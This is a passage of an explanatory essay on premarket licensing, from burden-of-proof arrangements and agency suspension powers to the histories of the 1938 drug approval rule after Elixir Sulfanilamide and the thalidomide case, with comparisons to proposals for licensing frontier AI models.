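# Disasters and premarket licensing for drugs, aircraft, nuclear reactors and AI

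## What is a premarket license, and how does it let a government stop a product?

A premarket license is legal permission that a maker needs before it can sell or operate a product. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new drug, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors. Most products need no such license. The maker of a new chair, for example, has to answer to a court or an agency only if the chair hurts someone or breaks a rule.

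The three systems began with laws passed in 1926 (aircraft), 1938 (drugs) and 1954 (reactors). A common account of all three is that people died and Congress responded. If licensing comes only after a disaster, AI will not be licensed until one happens. Researchers, companies and senators have proposed premarket licenses for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, but Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, found that the United States did not yet have even a registration rule for them.

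### Who has to prove what

People use "licensing" for several arrangements that differ in who bears the burden of proof, when they bear it, and what happens if nobody acts.

| Arrangement | Who must prove what | When | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative approval | The maker must show that the product meets the standard, usually safety | Before sale | The product stays off the market |
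| Automatic effect | The maker must file evidence; the agency must find a reason to object | Before sale, within a fixed period | Permission follows when the period ends |
| Registration | The maker must supply information; nobody has to prove safety | Usually before sale | A maker that has not filed may not sell; one that has filed may |
| After-the-fact enforcement | The agency, or an injured person, must prove a breach or a harm | After sale | The product stays on the market |

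American drug law has an example of each kind of premarket license, affirmative approval and automatic effect. The U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* prohibits anyone from shipping a new drug across state lines unless an approval is in effect. To get one, the maker submits a new drug application with full reports of the studies on whether the drug is safe and whether it works. The FDA has 180 days to approve the application or offer the maker a hearing, but if it misses the deadline, the drug still may not go on sale. The FDA must refuse a drug if its tests "do not show" that it is safe, or if there is too little information to tell.

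The same statute applies the weaker rule to the start of a clinical trial, in which a drug is tested on people. The trial may begin 30 days after the company sends the FDA its safety information and trial design, unless the FDA imposes a "clinical hold", which it must explain in writing. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier models, recounts that the 1938 drug law handled sales in much the same way, giving the agency 60 days to object. If an overworked agency never opens an application, the product stays off the market under affirmative approval but can be sold under automatic effect.

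Registration involves no verdict on the product. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, compare it to ticking a box, which tells the government who is doing what so that it can watch and respond if something goes wrong. A licensing agency, by contrast, reviews the product and deliberates before approving it. Guha and colleagues concede that the line blurs in practice. The Environmental Protection Agency "registers" pesticides, but only after weighing the costs and benefits of each, so the registration is in effect a license. Lawyers use the word "license" even more loosely, since the *Administrative Procedure Act* (1946), in the Statutes at Large, counts permits, certificates, approvals and registrations alike as licenses. Because a scheme's label is a poor guide, it is better to ask whether the agency can refuse a product and whether the product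 can go ahead if the agency does not respond.

After-the-fact enforcement is the oldest of the four. Huber (1983), in *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation*, observes that a court compensates people whom a product has injured but does nothing for those it merely put at risk. An agency that sets safety standards can act somewhat earlier, because it can bind a whole industry once it has evidence of harm, but it must still produce that evidence. Huber illustrates this with a 1980 Supreme Court case about benzene, an industrial chemical. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which sets workplace standards, wanted a policy on cancer-causing chemicals that would make employers prove an exposure was safe, and its benzene limit reflected that approach. The Court ruled that the agency itself had to demonstrate a "significant risk". If the FDA had refused a new food additive on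 equally thin evidence, it could have defended the refusal by saying that it did not know enough.

Huber criticized licensing, and his argument helps explain why people might hesitate to extend it. Suppose that the tests for a new pesticide cost $20 million and the maker expects to earn $19 million from it. The maker won't apply for a license, even if the pesticide is perfectly safe, and the farmers who might have bought it will never know. A maker also loses money every month it waits for a license, but saves money every month a new standard is delayed, which gives it good reason to litigate. Huber's point about products that never reach the market still holds, but his view that licensing agencies rarely had to weigh costs is partly out of date. The FDA must now use a structured comparison of a drug's benefits and risks, though that comparison leaves out what the maker spends on testing.

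### Stopping a dangerous product

The burden of proof still matters once a product is on sale, and an invented case shows what a license changes at that stage. A company has sold 50,000 plug-in devices that heat a scented liquid, through shops in thirty states, when a hospital notices several patients with the same kind of lung damage, all of whom had the device at home.

In a country where such devices need no license, the agency first has to find the product. It has no file on who makes the liquid, what is in it or which wholesalers carry it, so inspectors go from shop to shop. The agency then has to buy samples and pay a laboratory to identify the harmful ingredient. It also needs some evidence that the ingredient caused the injuries under normal use, because the company will suggest that mold or cigarettes did. Next it has to find a breach of the law, and there may be none, since a dangerous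 product can be legal if no rule covers the ingredient and the label is accurate. If there is a breach, the agency has to take its evidence to court and ask a judge to allow a seizure or forbid further sales. The company may keep selling until the judge agrees. If a second company sells a slightly different liquid, the agency may have to start again.

Now suppose the company needs a license that the same agency can suspend. The company has already filed the recipe, the factory's address and its safety tests, and quite possibly those tests would have exposed the problem before the first sale. If they did not, the agency checks the hospital reports against the file and decides whether the evidence still shows that the product is safe. If it thinks not, it suspends the license. Every sale after that is illegal, whatever a court later concludes about the product, and the breach is easy to prove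 because the agency only has to show that the company sold the product without a license in force. The company can contest the suspension, but its product stays off the shelves in the meantime.

Suspending the license does nothing about the 50,000 devices already in people's homes, which still call for warnings and a recall. The license gives the agency a file on the product and a simple offense to enforce, and it changes who bears the burden of delay, but none of this helps until the agency learns that patients have been harmed.

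### The power in current law

All three agencies can stop a product's sale or operation. The FDA can withdraw a drug's approval after notice and a chance for a hearing, and the U.S. Code lets the Secretary of Health and Human Services suspend the approval immediately on finding an imminent hazard to public health. The FAA can suspend or revoke any certificate it has issued to an aircraft or its maker if it decides after an investigation that safety requires it, and the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* lets it make the order effective immediately in an emergency. The NRC can revoke a reactor's license, and in cases of extreme importance to health and safety, the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* lets it take back the nuclear fuel, or enter the plant and run it, before the usual hearings.

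The FDA can withdraw a drug's approval without proving that the drug is harmful, as long as new evidence, taken together with the old, leaves it "not shown to be safe". The NRC may revoke a license because of any condition that would have justified refusing the original application. In both systems, the maker still bears the burden of proof after the product is on sale. The agency can ask again whether the product qualifies for a license, without having to prove a separate case against it. The FAA's power is more limited, because it must decide that safety requires an order before issuing one, and the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent body, can reverse the order on appeal.

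Makers have protections too. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, a federal agency must by default give written notice of its reasons and a chance to put things right before it suspends or revokes a license. The exceptions are willful violations and cases where public health, interest or safety requires otherwise. In aviation, an ordinary appeal puts the FAA's order on hold. An emergency order takes effect immediately, but the holder has 48 hours to ask the Board to review whether there was an emergency. The Board must answer within five days and settle the whole appeal within 60. For drugs, Congress gave the emergency power only to the Secretary, or whoever is acting as Secretary, and not to the FDA. After the power is used, the FDA must offer the maker a prompt hearing, under the rule *Withdrawal of approval of an application or abbreviated application*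 in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations.

Governments can also stop products without relying on a license. A judge can issue an injunction ordering the maker of almost anything to stop selling it. Carmakers often recall vehicles over safety defects, although no federal agency has to approve a model's safety before it goes on sale. The U.S. Code has a section on recalling controlled substances that is separate from its rules on drug approval. Emergency powers can also fall outside the ordinary licensing procedure. Since a reorganization in 1980, the NRC's chairman has held all of the commission's functions in an emergency at a particular facility, according to the agency's *Governing Legislation*.

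A government can gain the power to stop a product by requiring registration, even without a test. Hadfield proposes that developers of the most advanced AI models tell the government, in confidence, how large each model is, what data they trained it on and what they know about its risks. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model's registration was valid, perhaps every time their software called on it, and would face penalties for using an unregistered one. The government could then quickly halt a model's use by suspending its registration. Hadfield leaves open whether a business running a downloaded copy on its own machines would also have to check. This is a large gap, because a copy on a private server is about as hard to reach as the devices in people's homes.

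The power to halt sales comes from a rule that nobody may sell a product without a valid entry on the government's list. A safety review before sale is a separate and more demanding requirement. After a disaster, a legislature can create recall powers, stiffen penalties, make lawsuits easier or set up a register, all without requiring anyone to prove safety in advance.

### Testing the claim that disasters produce licensing

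*Certified Safe* gives the common account. It begins with Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid medicine that killed more than 100 people in 1937, and moves on to the drug law of 1938. It says it "took another tragedy" to bring the stronger amendments of 1962. It then compares the present state of AI to the quiet before the 1937 poisonings.

Huber offers a competing explanation. He argues that Congress sets standards when it discovers that something already in use is intolerably dangerous, and requires licenses when it fears something new. He uses this to explain why cars and coal burning are subject to standards, while aircraft and nuclear plants need licenses. He thinks the reason is political, because existing products have owners and customers who will fight restrictions, whereas hardly anyone misses a product that never appeared. On that view, a disaster should normally lead to a standard,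 and novelty should lead to licensing whether or not anyone has died. However, Huber was generalizing from the statutes as they stood in 1983 and did not trace how each one passed. Doing that means answering three questions about each law's history.

*Did the disaster come before the law?* The 1954 reactor law fails this test because Congress passed it before any commercial reactor had run. The disaster must also involve the product that the law covers. Harm in another country can count if American legislators knew of it.

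*Did the disaster put the licensing clause into the law?* A safety statute usually combines labeling rules, inspections, penalties and perhaps a license. Deaths may lead Congress to pass a bill that already included a license, or to pass a law without one. The best evidence is the text of the bill before and after the disaster. If a licensing clause appears only afterwards and addresses the specific failure that killed people, that is about as clear a sign of the disaster's influence as legislative history provides.

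*Would the clause have passed without the disaster?* No document can settle this, and the answer is a matter of degree. It helps to know how close the bill was to passing beforehand and who wanted it. Sometimes the industry did, and an industry that asks for regulation may get it without a crash. The FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr*, a short life of the first federal aviation regulator, credits commercial air interests with pressing the government for the safety standards that came with the 1926 law. If Congress would have passed the same clause a few years later anyway, the disaster only brought the licensing requirement forward, which may have saved some lives.

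## Did the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths create the 1938 drug approval rule?

The deaths of 1937 led Congress to add a premarket license for new drugs to a reform bill. Versions of the bill had been before Congress since 1933, but none had included such a license. The deaths explain less of the rest of the bill, which would probably have become law in some form anyway.

Federal control of medicines began before 1938. The first drug law in the timeline *History of Federal Regulation* is the Biologics Act of 1902. Biologics are medicines that come from living things, such as vaccines and serums. Ordinary drugs came under federal law with the Food and Drugs Act of 1906, but their makers did not need permission to sell them.

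### Harmful drugs under the 1906 Act

The 1906 Act made it illegal to ship "adulterated" or "misbranded" drugs between states. *A Legislative History of the Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (Lehnhard, 1973), written for Congress's research service, explains that a drug was adulterated if it fell below the official standard for a drug of that name, or below the strength and purity its maker claimed. It was misbranded if its label misstated the contents or left out alcohol, narcotics or a few other listed substances, or if it imitated another product. Neither definition depended on whether the drug was dangerous. *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* (Cavers, 1939), by a law professor who had helped to draft the first reform bill, explains that the FDA could not prevent the distribution of a lethal drug if it had the strength its maker claimed and an accurate label.

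The law was not much better at stopping false claims. In 1911 the Supreme Court held that the ban on misbranding covered statements about what a drug was, not what it could cure. Congress responded a year later with the Sherley Amendment, which banned "false and fraudulent" claims of a cure, so prosecutors had to prove that the seller meant to deceive. Cavers gives the example of Banbar, an extract of horsetail weed for diabetics. The weed was harmless in itself, but a diabetic who took it instead of insulin would die. The government prosecuted Banbar's producer under the amendment and lost.

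The FDA, then part of the Department of Agriculture, looked for violations among goods already on sale. When it found one, it asked a federal court to condemn the goods or the Department of Justice to prosecute the seller. If the owner contested a seizure, the government had to prove its case.

### Two hundred and forty gallons

Sulfanilamide was a new and very effective treatment for streptococcal infections. It had saved President Roosevelt's son, according to the Food and Drug Law Institute's *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (2018), and patients had taken it safely for some time as a tablet or powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported that customers in the South wanted it as a liquid. The company's chief chemist found that it would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a poison commonly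 used as antifreeze. Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, an FDA staff writer's history, recounts that the company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavor, appearance and fragrance, and that the company then sent out 633 shipments. Nobody tested it on animals. A search of the medical journals would have turned up existing reports that diethylene glycol could damage the kidneys.

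The first shipments left in early September. On October 11 doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, told the American Medical Association that an unfamiliar sulfanilamide product was killing people, and the association's laboratory identified the solvent as the cause. The FDA heard of the deaths three days later from a physician in New York. By then Massengill had telegraphed more than 1,000 salesmen, druggists and doctors to ask for the product back, but had not told them it was lethal. The FDA made the company send a second message, which called the return "imperative" and warned of danger to life.

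Because nobody had filed anything with the government about the elixir, the inspectors had to trace it themselves. The FDA assigned nearly all of its 239 inspectors and field chemists to the search. They went through shipping records and order slips, 20,000 of them in one establishment, and tracked down the company's 200 salesmen, one of whom would not talk until Texas authorities jailed him. Some druggists had sold the elixir without a prescription to people whose names they did not know. A woman in East St. Louis told an inspector that she had destroyed her bottle, but she had thrown it from a window into an alley, where he found it unbroken and still holding enough to kill a child.

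Massengill had made 240 gallons of the elixir. The search recovered 234 gallons and one pint, and patients drank the rest. Cavers, writing little more than a year later, put the deaths at no fewer than 73 and perhaps more than 90. Ballentine counts more than 100 in 15 states, and Lehnhard counts 107. The medical article *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (1995) gives 105, which The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* divides into 71 adults and 34 children. The early counts were probably too low because some deaths were discovered later. One South Carolina doctor told an inspector that he had given the elixir to five patients and that all of them had lived. The inspector asked around the town, visited a grave and learned that four of the doctor's patients had died.

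The FDA could legally seize the elixir only because its name was false. Strictly, an "elixir" is a solution in alcohol, and Massengill's product contained none, so the drug was misbranded. The label did not mention the poison, diethylene glycol, but the 1906 Act did not require it to. The government made 25 seizures for misbranding. Ballentine thinks that if Massengill had called the product a "solution", the FDA would have had no authority to recover it and many more people would have died. That may overstate what the seizures achieved, because the company was taking back stock at its own expense, and newspapers, state officials and most doctors were helping. But the agency would have been powerless against a maker or druggist who refused to cooperate. Massengill's owner said that he had filled a legitimate demand and did not feel responsible, and apart from the false name, federal law gave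 little ground to contradict him.

### A reform bill with no license in it

Government officials already knew in 1933 that the 1906 Act was weak. That year Rexford Tugwell, an assistant secretary of agriculture, asked the head of the FDA, Walter Campbell, whether it was adequate. Campbell said it was not, and Tugwell got the President's permission to have a new law drafted. FDA officials, department lawyers and a few outside advisers, including Cavers, wrote the bill that spring. They were told to strengthen the existing system of policing rather than replace it, so the bill did not require licenses for drugs. In 1939 Cavers thought that licensing would "greatly augment consumer protection" if it were feasible, but he was sure that Congress would not have passed anything so ambitious, and he doubted that science or the agency was ready for it.

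The bill did ban dangerous drugs. The drafters could not ban poisonous ingredients outright, as they could for food, because many useful drugs are poisonous in large doses. They therefore defined a drug as adulterated if it "is or may be dangerous to health" when patients used it as the label directed, and a later version dropped the words "or may be". The ban would have let the FDA seize the elixir because it was dangerous. But Massengill would not have had to show anyone a test before selling it, so the FDA would still have been acting after people had started to die. Cavers wrote that it was "quite possible" the disaster would have occurred even if Congress had already passed one of these bills. He may have stopped short of calling it certain because the prospect of prosecution might have frightened some companies into testing.

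Senator Royal Copeland of New York, a physician and former city health commissioner, introduced the bill as S. 1944 on June 12, 1933. He later admitted he had not read all of it. The makers of foods, drugs and cosmetics sold about $10 billion of goods a year and had some presence in every congressional district. Drug companies said the bill would take away Americans' right to treat themselves, and one magazine article warned that people might need a prescription for aspirin. The FDA, which could not spend public money on lobbying, collected its worst cases, all of them legal products, into an exhibit that a reporter named the "American Chamber of Horrors". According to the FDA, it included an eyelash dye that had blinded some women and a radium tonic that killed its users slowly and painfully.

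The longest fights were over seizures, advertising and the courts. When the FDA thought a product dangerous or grossly fraudulent, it seized stocks in many places at once, and the maker had to defend its goods in courts all over the country. Makers of proprietary medicines, such as the company behind Vicks, wanted to stop this. In 1935 Senator Josiah Bailey of North Carolina, the home state of Vicks, proposed to limit the FDA to a single seizure of a misbranded product unless it was "imminently dangerous". He also proposed to move the ban on dangerous drugs from the adulteration section to the misbranding section, where the limit would apply. Cavers pointed out that a useless remedy can kill by keeping a patient from a real one, and that Bailey's limit would protect such products. The Senate adopted the amendments by 44 votes to 29.

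The second fight was about who should police advertising. The FDA wanted the job, but the Federal Trade Commission already had it and lobbied hard to keep it. The commission could order an advertiser to stop making a false claim, and if the advertiser ignored the order, the commission could get a court to issue the same order. In June 1936 the House and Senate agreed on nearly everything else in the bill but deadlocked on advertising. A Tennessee congressman asked the House whether it wanted to give control of advertising to Tugwell or leave it with the commission, where several former House members had jobs. The House chose the commission by 190 votes to 70, and the bill died.

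Apple growers were behind the third. They sprayed their fruit with lead and arsenic, and the FDA limited how much could remain on it. Under the 1906 Act these limits were not legally binding, so in each contested case the government had to persuade a jury that a seemingly tiny residue was dangerous. The new bill made the limits binding. The growers wanted judges to be able to re-examine the evidence and overrule the government's scientists.

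None of this concerned testing drugs before sale or showed that Congress was unwilling to act. The Senate passed versions of the bill in May 1935 and March 1937, and the House passed one in June 1936, so Lehnhard is wrong that Congress took no action toward a new law until the elixir disaster. Cavers says there was "seldom reason to doubt" that some new law would pass, and that the supporters' real worry was how much of the bill would be left.

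### Copeland's license and the one that Congress passed

Copeland introduced a separate bill, S. 3073, during Congress's short session in the fall of 1937, soon after the deaths. It covered any drug that was "not generally recognized as safe" for the use on its label. The bill required affirmative approval, so nobody could ship such a drug between states unless its packer held a notice from the Secretary of Agriculture finding the drug "not unsafe for use". The Senate passed S. 3073 without debate on May 5, 1938, although the same senators had argued with one another about seizures and advertising.

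Representative Virgil Chapman of Kentucky introduced a similar but fuller bill in the House. A House committee added it, with minor changes, to the main food and drug bill, where it became section 505 of the *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1938). Cavers judged that the elixir deaths were "directly responsible for adding a new and important provision".

| | What the maker had to do before sale | What happened if the government did nothing |
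|---|---|---|
| S. 1944 (1933) | Nothing | The drug went on sale |
| S. 3073 (1937) | Obtain a finding that the drug was "not unsafe" | The drug stayed off the market |
| Section 505 (1938) | File an application with evidence of safety | The drug could go on sale on the 60th day |

Section 505 required an application for every "new drug", meaning one that qualified experts did not generally recognize as safe for the use on its label. A drug could also count as new if experts had come to accept it only through tests and few people had yet used it. The application had to contain:

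- full reports of the investigations into whether the drug was safe
- a full list of its components
- a full statement of its composition
- a description of how the maker would manufacture, process and pack it
- samples, if the Secretary wanted them
- the proposed labeling

The Secretary had to refuse the application if the maker had not done adequate tests "by all methods reasonably applicable", if the tests showed the drug to be unsafe or did not show it to be safe, if the factory could not keep the drug to its standard of strength and purity, or if there was too little information to decide. The maker bore the burden of proof on all four grounds, much as it does today, so an uninformative test counted against the drug.

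Under the 1938 act, an application took effect on the 60th day after filing unless the Secretary wrote to the maker to postpone it, and he could not postpone it beyond the 180th day. To refuse it, he had to notify the maker, offer a hearing and issue his refusal before it took effect. If he missed the deadline, the drug could go on sale however poor the evidence was. Congress reversed this only in 1962, when, as *New Rules for New Drugs* puts it, the FDA "had affirmatively to say yes". On this point, Copeland's bill was closer to the 1962 law than the bill that passed in 1938 was. The softer rule may have been in Chapman's bill from the start or added in committee, but in either case it made the clause easier for the drug trade to accept.

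Once a drug was on sale, the burden of proof also moved to the government. The Secretary could suspend an application if he found that it contained a false statement, or if clinical experience or new kinds of test showed that the drug was unsafe. He could not suspend it merely because the drug was "not shown to be safe", the standard under which the FDA can withdraw an approval today. Read literally, the clause did not let him suspend an application because his staff had overlooked a bad result in the original file. He would have had to rely on another part of the Act, which classed a drug as misbranded if it was dangerous when taken as directed, and the government would have had to prove the danger.

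If section 505 had been in force in June 1937, Massengill would have needed to file an application, because nobody had used sulfanilamide in this solvent before and experts could hardly have recognized the mixture as safe. The application would have listed diethylene glycol and included no safety tests, and the FDA could have refused it for the missing tests alone. More probably, Massengill would have tested the elixir on animals to complete the application, and then dropped the product. The law could still have failed if the company had decided that a familiar drug in liquid form was not "new" and skipped the application, although it would then have risked prosecution and the destruction of its stock. It could also have failed if the application had sat unread for 60 days, after which it would have taken effect automatically.

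The timing of the clause is further evidence that it was a response to the deaths. Most of the Act took effect a year after the President signed it, but Section 505 took effect the day he signed it, June 25, 1938, along with the bans on dangerous drugs and harmful cosmetics.

### How the deaths worked on Congress

The disaster came before the approval clause and involved the kind of product the clause covers. The clause also addresses the failure that killed people, the maker's neglect of simple tests. A legislative record can rarely provide stronger evidence that a disaster led to a rule. It is less clear how the deaths had this effect and whether they got the whole Act passed.

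The FDA holds that the public outcry reshaped the drug provisions and "propelled the bill itself through Congress". *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), an article on the 1938 Act, says that scholars of regulation commonly tell this kind of story, in which a dramatic event stirs up public opinion and elected officials respond with a new rule. The article contrasts this "tragedy narrative" with capture theory, which holds that regulation ends up serving the industry it governs.

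Cavers had no doubt that the deaths produced the clause, but his account does not fit that narrative well. He was most struck by how few people had heard of the Act. The *New York Times* seems to have put the bill on its front page only once in five years, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Cavers blamed publishers who feared for their advertising revenue and a President who never made the bill a priority. Five months after it became law, consumer organizations were still writing to the FDA to ask about the bill's progress. The public knew about the elixir, because newspapers and radio stations carried the warnings, and a woman whose child had died wrote to Roosevelt to beg him to prevent such sales. But probably few voters were following S. 3073 or comparing its wording with Chapman's.

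The deaths seem to have left nobody willing to argue against the rule. The drug trade did not defend Massengill. Most of the trade-magazine articles that the American Institute of the History of Pharmacy describes in *Sulfanilamide and the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* blamed either doctors or manufacturers, and one found "no excuse" for using the solvent except to gain a competitive advantage. A company that had fought the ban on dangerous drugs for four years could hardly argue in the spring of 1938 that testing was too much to ask. The rule also placed little burden on established firms at first, because it did not apply to the drugs they were already selling.

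FDA officials also pressed for a new law. Campbell used the deaths to argue for one, and declared in 1937 that it was unfortunate to have to proceed against a poison on "a technical and trivial charge of misbranding". But in the statement that Ballentine quotes, he asked for an Act requiring drugs to be safe when used as directed, which the pending bill already did, and he did not mention a license. Reason's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a review of a history of the FDA by the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter, describes him as documenting how its officials exploited opportunities to extend their influence. In *Reputation and Power*, an outline and introduction for that history, Carpenter (2007) argues that the FDA owes much of its power to its reputation as a protector of patients. If he is right, the recall may have mattered as well as the deaths, because Congress was being asked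 to trust the FDA with a new power months after its inspectors had tracked the elixir across the country and recovered nearly all of it.

Congress does not appear to have rushed the whole Act through after the deaths. The fall session ended without a House vote on the main bill. In early 1938 Congress passed a separate law that settled the advertising question in the trade commission's favor, and the House committee did not report the food and drug bill until April. The apple growers were still fighting in May. They had persuaded a majority of the committee to let any federal district court block a regulation for the whole country, and Secretary of Agriculture Henry Wallace wrote that his department would rather keep the 1906 Act than accept the bill with this provision. So, seven months after the elixir deaths, the department responsible for drug safety was prepared to give up the new-drug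 clause over a dispute about court procedure. The House passed the bill with the growers' provision on June 1, and negotiators from the two chambers softened it enough for both to agree. They also settled the quarrel over seizures, with a limit that Cavers thought harmless.

Ballentine says that by 1937 "most of the arguments had been resolved", but Congress did not settle the three big ones until 1938. The bill had died in 1936 over advertising, so the advertising settlement partly explains why it passed two years later. Tugwell, whose name opponents had used against the bill from the beginning, resigned in 1937, which removed another obstacle. The deaths probably made it more embarrassing for Congress to fail again, and the Food and Drug Law Institute says they "pushed the bill into law". But the Institute, like Cavers, also credits women's groups that had worked for the bill for years,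 and it doubts that the bill could have passed without public support. A fair guess is that without the elixir Congress would still have passed a food and drug law in 1938 or soon afterwards, but with no new-drug clause.

The last part of that guess is the better supported. The people who wrote the 1933 bill were instructed to keep to the existing system of policing, and no version of the bill before the elixir had a license for drugs. Cavers, one of the drafters, still thought in 1939 that a general licensing system was out of reach. Other drugs had been harming people for years without leading to a licensing clause in the bill. Campbell's statement listed deaths and blindness from dinitrophenol, which he said had been "recklessly placed upon the market" some years earlier, and fatal liver damage from cinchophen, a common remedy for rheumatism. The elixir killed over a few weeks, many of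 its victims were children, there was one company to blame, and any member of Congress could understand the test that would have prevented the deaths. A drug that killed more slowly would have had to compete for attention with the issues of apples and advertising.

Huber expected harm from existing products to lead to standards, with licenses reserved for new products. The 1938 Act made the same distinction, although a disaster led to it. A drug already sold under the 1906 Act needed no application as long as its label made the same claims. If cinchophen's makers kept those claims unchanged, they could go on selling it unless the government proved it was dangerous. The makers of a new rheumatism drug had to wait 60 days before selling it, even if it had never hurt anyone.

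## How did thalidomide, never approved in the United States, change its drug law?

Thalidomide was a sleeping pill that stopped the limbs of unborn children from developing normally. An American company applied to sell it in 1960 under the 1938 rule, but the FDA never approved it. Congress still responded with the Drug Amendments of 1962, which ended the automatic clearance of new drugs and made companies prove that their drugs work. The case fits the common account poorly, because nearly all the injured children lived in other countries and the existing licensing rule had kept the drug off the American market.

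### Sixty days at a time

The William S. Merrell Company of Cincinnati applied to the FDA for approval to sell thalidomide on September 12, 1960, according to the agency's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*. Merrell had licensed the drug from the German firm Chemie Grünenthal, which sold it as a safer substitute for older sedatives. UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe* reports that West Germans were taking a million doses a day in 1960 and that Merrell regarded American approval as a formality. The FDA gave the application to its newest medical officer, Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had started work on August 1. In an oral history for the FDA, she recalled that her supervisors thought a sleeping pill would be "a very easy one".

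If the FDA raised no objection within 60 days, Merrell could start selling thalidomide. Reviewers got a reminder on the 59th day, and Kelsey understood that an application had once gone through because nobody acted in time. Three people reviewed Merrell's application. The chemist, Lee Geismar, had trained in Germany and found mistakes in Merrell's translations of the original studies. The pharmacologist noticed that animals absorbed the drug poorly, so their survival of large doses was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. Kelsey found that most of the thirty or so reports from doctors were testimonials. The reviewers told Merrell that the application was incomplete.

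The 1938 Act did not let the government postpone an application beyond the 180th day, yet Merrell's application for thalidomide stayed open for almost eighteen months. The reviewers never formally refused it, which would have required them to offer Merrell a hearing. Instead, they kept finding it incomplete, and each resubmission apparently gave them another 60 days to object.

In early 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* reporting that patients who had taken thalidomide for some time had developed a painful tingling in their arms and feet. Joseph Murray, who handled the application for Merrell, said he had seen it at about the same time, but he had not mentioned it in several phone calls. After a trip to Europe, he suggested that a poor diet might be the cause. Kelsey reasoned that if a few months of the drug could damage an adult's nerves, nobody knew what nine months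 of it might do to a fetus. She had studied how pregnant animals and their embryos process drugs, according to The University of Chicago Magazine's *Keeping watch*, and several of her FDA colleagues were already worried about drugs in pregnancy. Merrell had studied thalidomide only in late pregnancy and was unwilling to do more studies, but it offered to put a warning on the label.

Merrell pressed the FDA hard. Murray complained that the company was missing the Christmas season, when sedatives sold best, and Kelsey told *Life* that Merrell's people called as often as three times a week. They went to her superior, who backed her. In September 1961 Merrell brought together its own clinical investigators to argue for approval. The criticism of the FDA stopped when someone asked whether the drug was safe in pregnancy, because nobody had the data.

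On November 30, 1961, Murray told the FDA that the German maker was taking thalidomide off the market. Widukind Lenz, a German pediatrician, and William McBride, an Australian obstetrician, had separately linked the drug to babies born with stunted or missing arms or legs. Merrell withdrew its application on March 8, 1962.

Kelsey had not predicted the deformities and was "very surprised" by the news. She described her objections as "really on theoretical grounds", since Merrell had never shown that the drug was safe. An agency that had to prove danger before acting could hardly have stopped thalidomide in 1960, when it did not even know about the nerve damage. The 1938 rule let Kelsey hold the drug back because she did not know enough about it. If she had agreed that the application was an easy one, Americans could have been buying the pill for more than a year before the news came from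 Germany. The political scientist David Seidman, in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977), attributes the escape to luck and to a dedication that no system should assume is typical.

### Two and a half million tablets

Thalidomide still reached about 20,000 Americans. The 1938 Act exempted drugs that companies sent to qualified experts for testing, and in practice nobody supervised the tests. Merrell gave the FDA the names of thirty or forty investigators but had supplied more than a thousand doctors. The FDA later obtained instructions telling Merrell's salesmen to present the drug as virtually approved. The salesmen's job was to make doctors familiar with the drug, and they told doctors not to bother much with records.

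Seidman counts more than 2.5 million tablets, 1,200 physicians and 624 patients reported as pregnant in Merrell's trials. The FDA found 17 affected babies in the United States. In about seven cases the family had obtained the drug abroad, and in about ten the mother had taken Merrell's trial supplies, according to FDA historian John Swann in *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*. Lehnhard gives nine cases from trial supplies, based on a 1962 survey of 3,879 women of childbearing age who had received the drug. Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* counts only 207 pregnant patients and attributes all 17 babies to them, which contradicts both Swann and Kelsey.

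Kelsey did not think the FDA had found every case. Some women may never have known what they had taken, some families kept quiet, and nobody could count the miscarriages. Worldwide, Swann puts the number of children with birth defects at 8,000 to 10,000, plus an unknown number of stillbirths, and Tantibanchachai puts it above 10,000.

Merrell's first warning letter, in December 1961, went only to a limited group of doctors, such as those it had named to the FDA. The rest heard in February or March. In April the FDA asked for a complete list, then began visiting every doctor on it. Unlike in 1937, when its inspectors had to trace the elixir without a file, the FDA already had a file on thalidomide, but that file left out nearly all the doctors who held the drug.

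The casual distribution misled people abroad too. A German researcher, H. Weicker, wrote to American medical centers to ask whether they had seen the deformities. Only one had, in Cincinnati, where Merrell was based. Weicker believed thalidomide was on general sale in the United States, so the near absence of American cases seemed to show that the drug was not the cause.

### A bill about prices

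Congress already had a drug bill before it. In 1959, Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee, who chaired the Senate's antitrust subcommittee, opened hearings on the price of medicines. *The price of pills* (Wilkening, 2019) describes an earlier report on antibiotics that had covered much of the same ground. The report found that three manufacturers made 47.4 percent of all antibiotics in 1956, and that between a third and a half of the price went to marketing.

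The hearings revealed problems besides price. A former drug company executive complained about the industry's advertising and added that some of the products did not work. Swann also describes how an advertisement might cite a journal article praising nitroglycerin, a heart drug, when the article was about a different dosage form from the one on sale.

Kefauver introduced a bill in 1961 to lower drug prices, partly by changing patent law. It would also have given the FDA more control over drug testing. The drug industry, the American Medical Association, many medical researchers and some of his fellow Democrats opposed it. The Kennedy White House did not support it at first.

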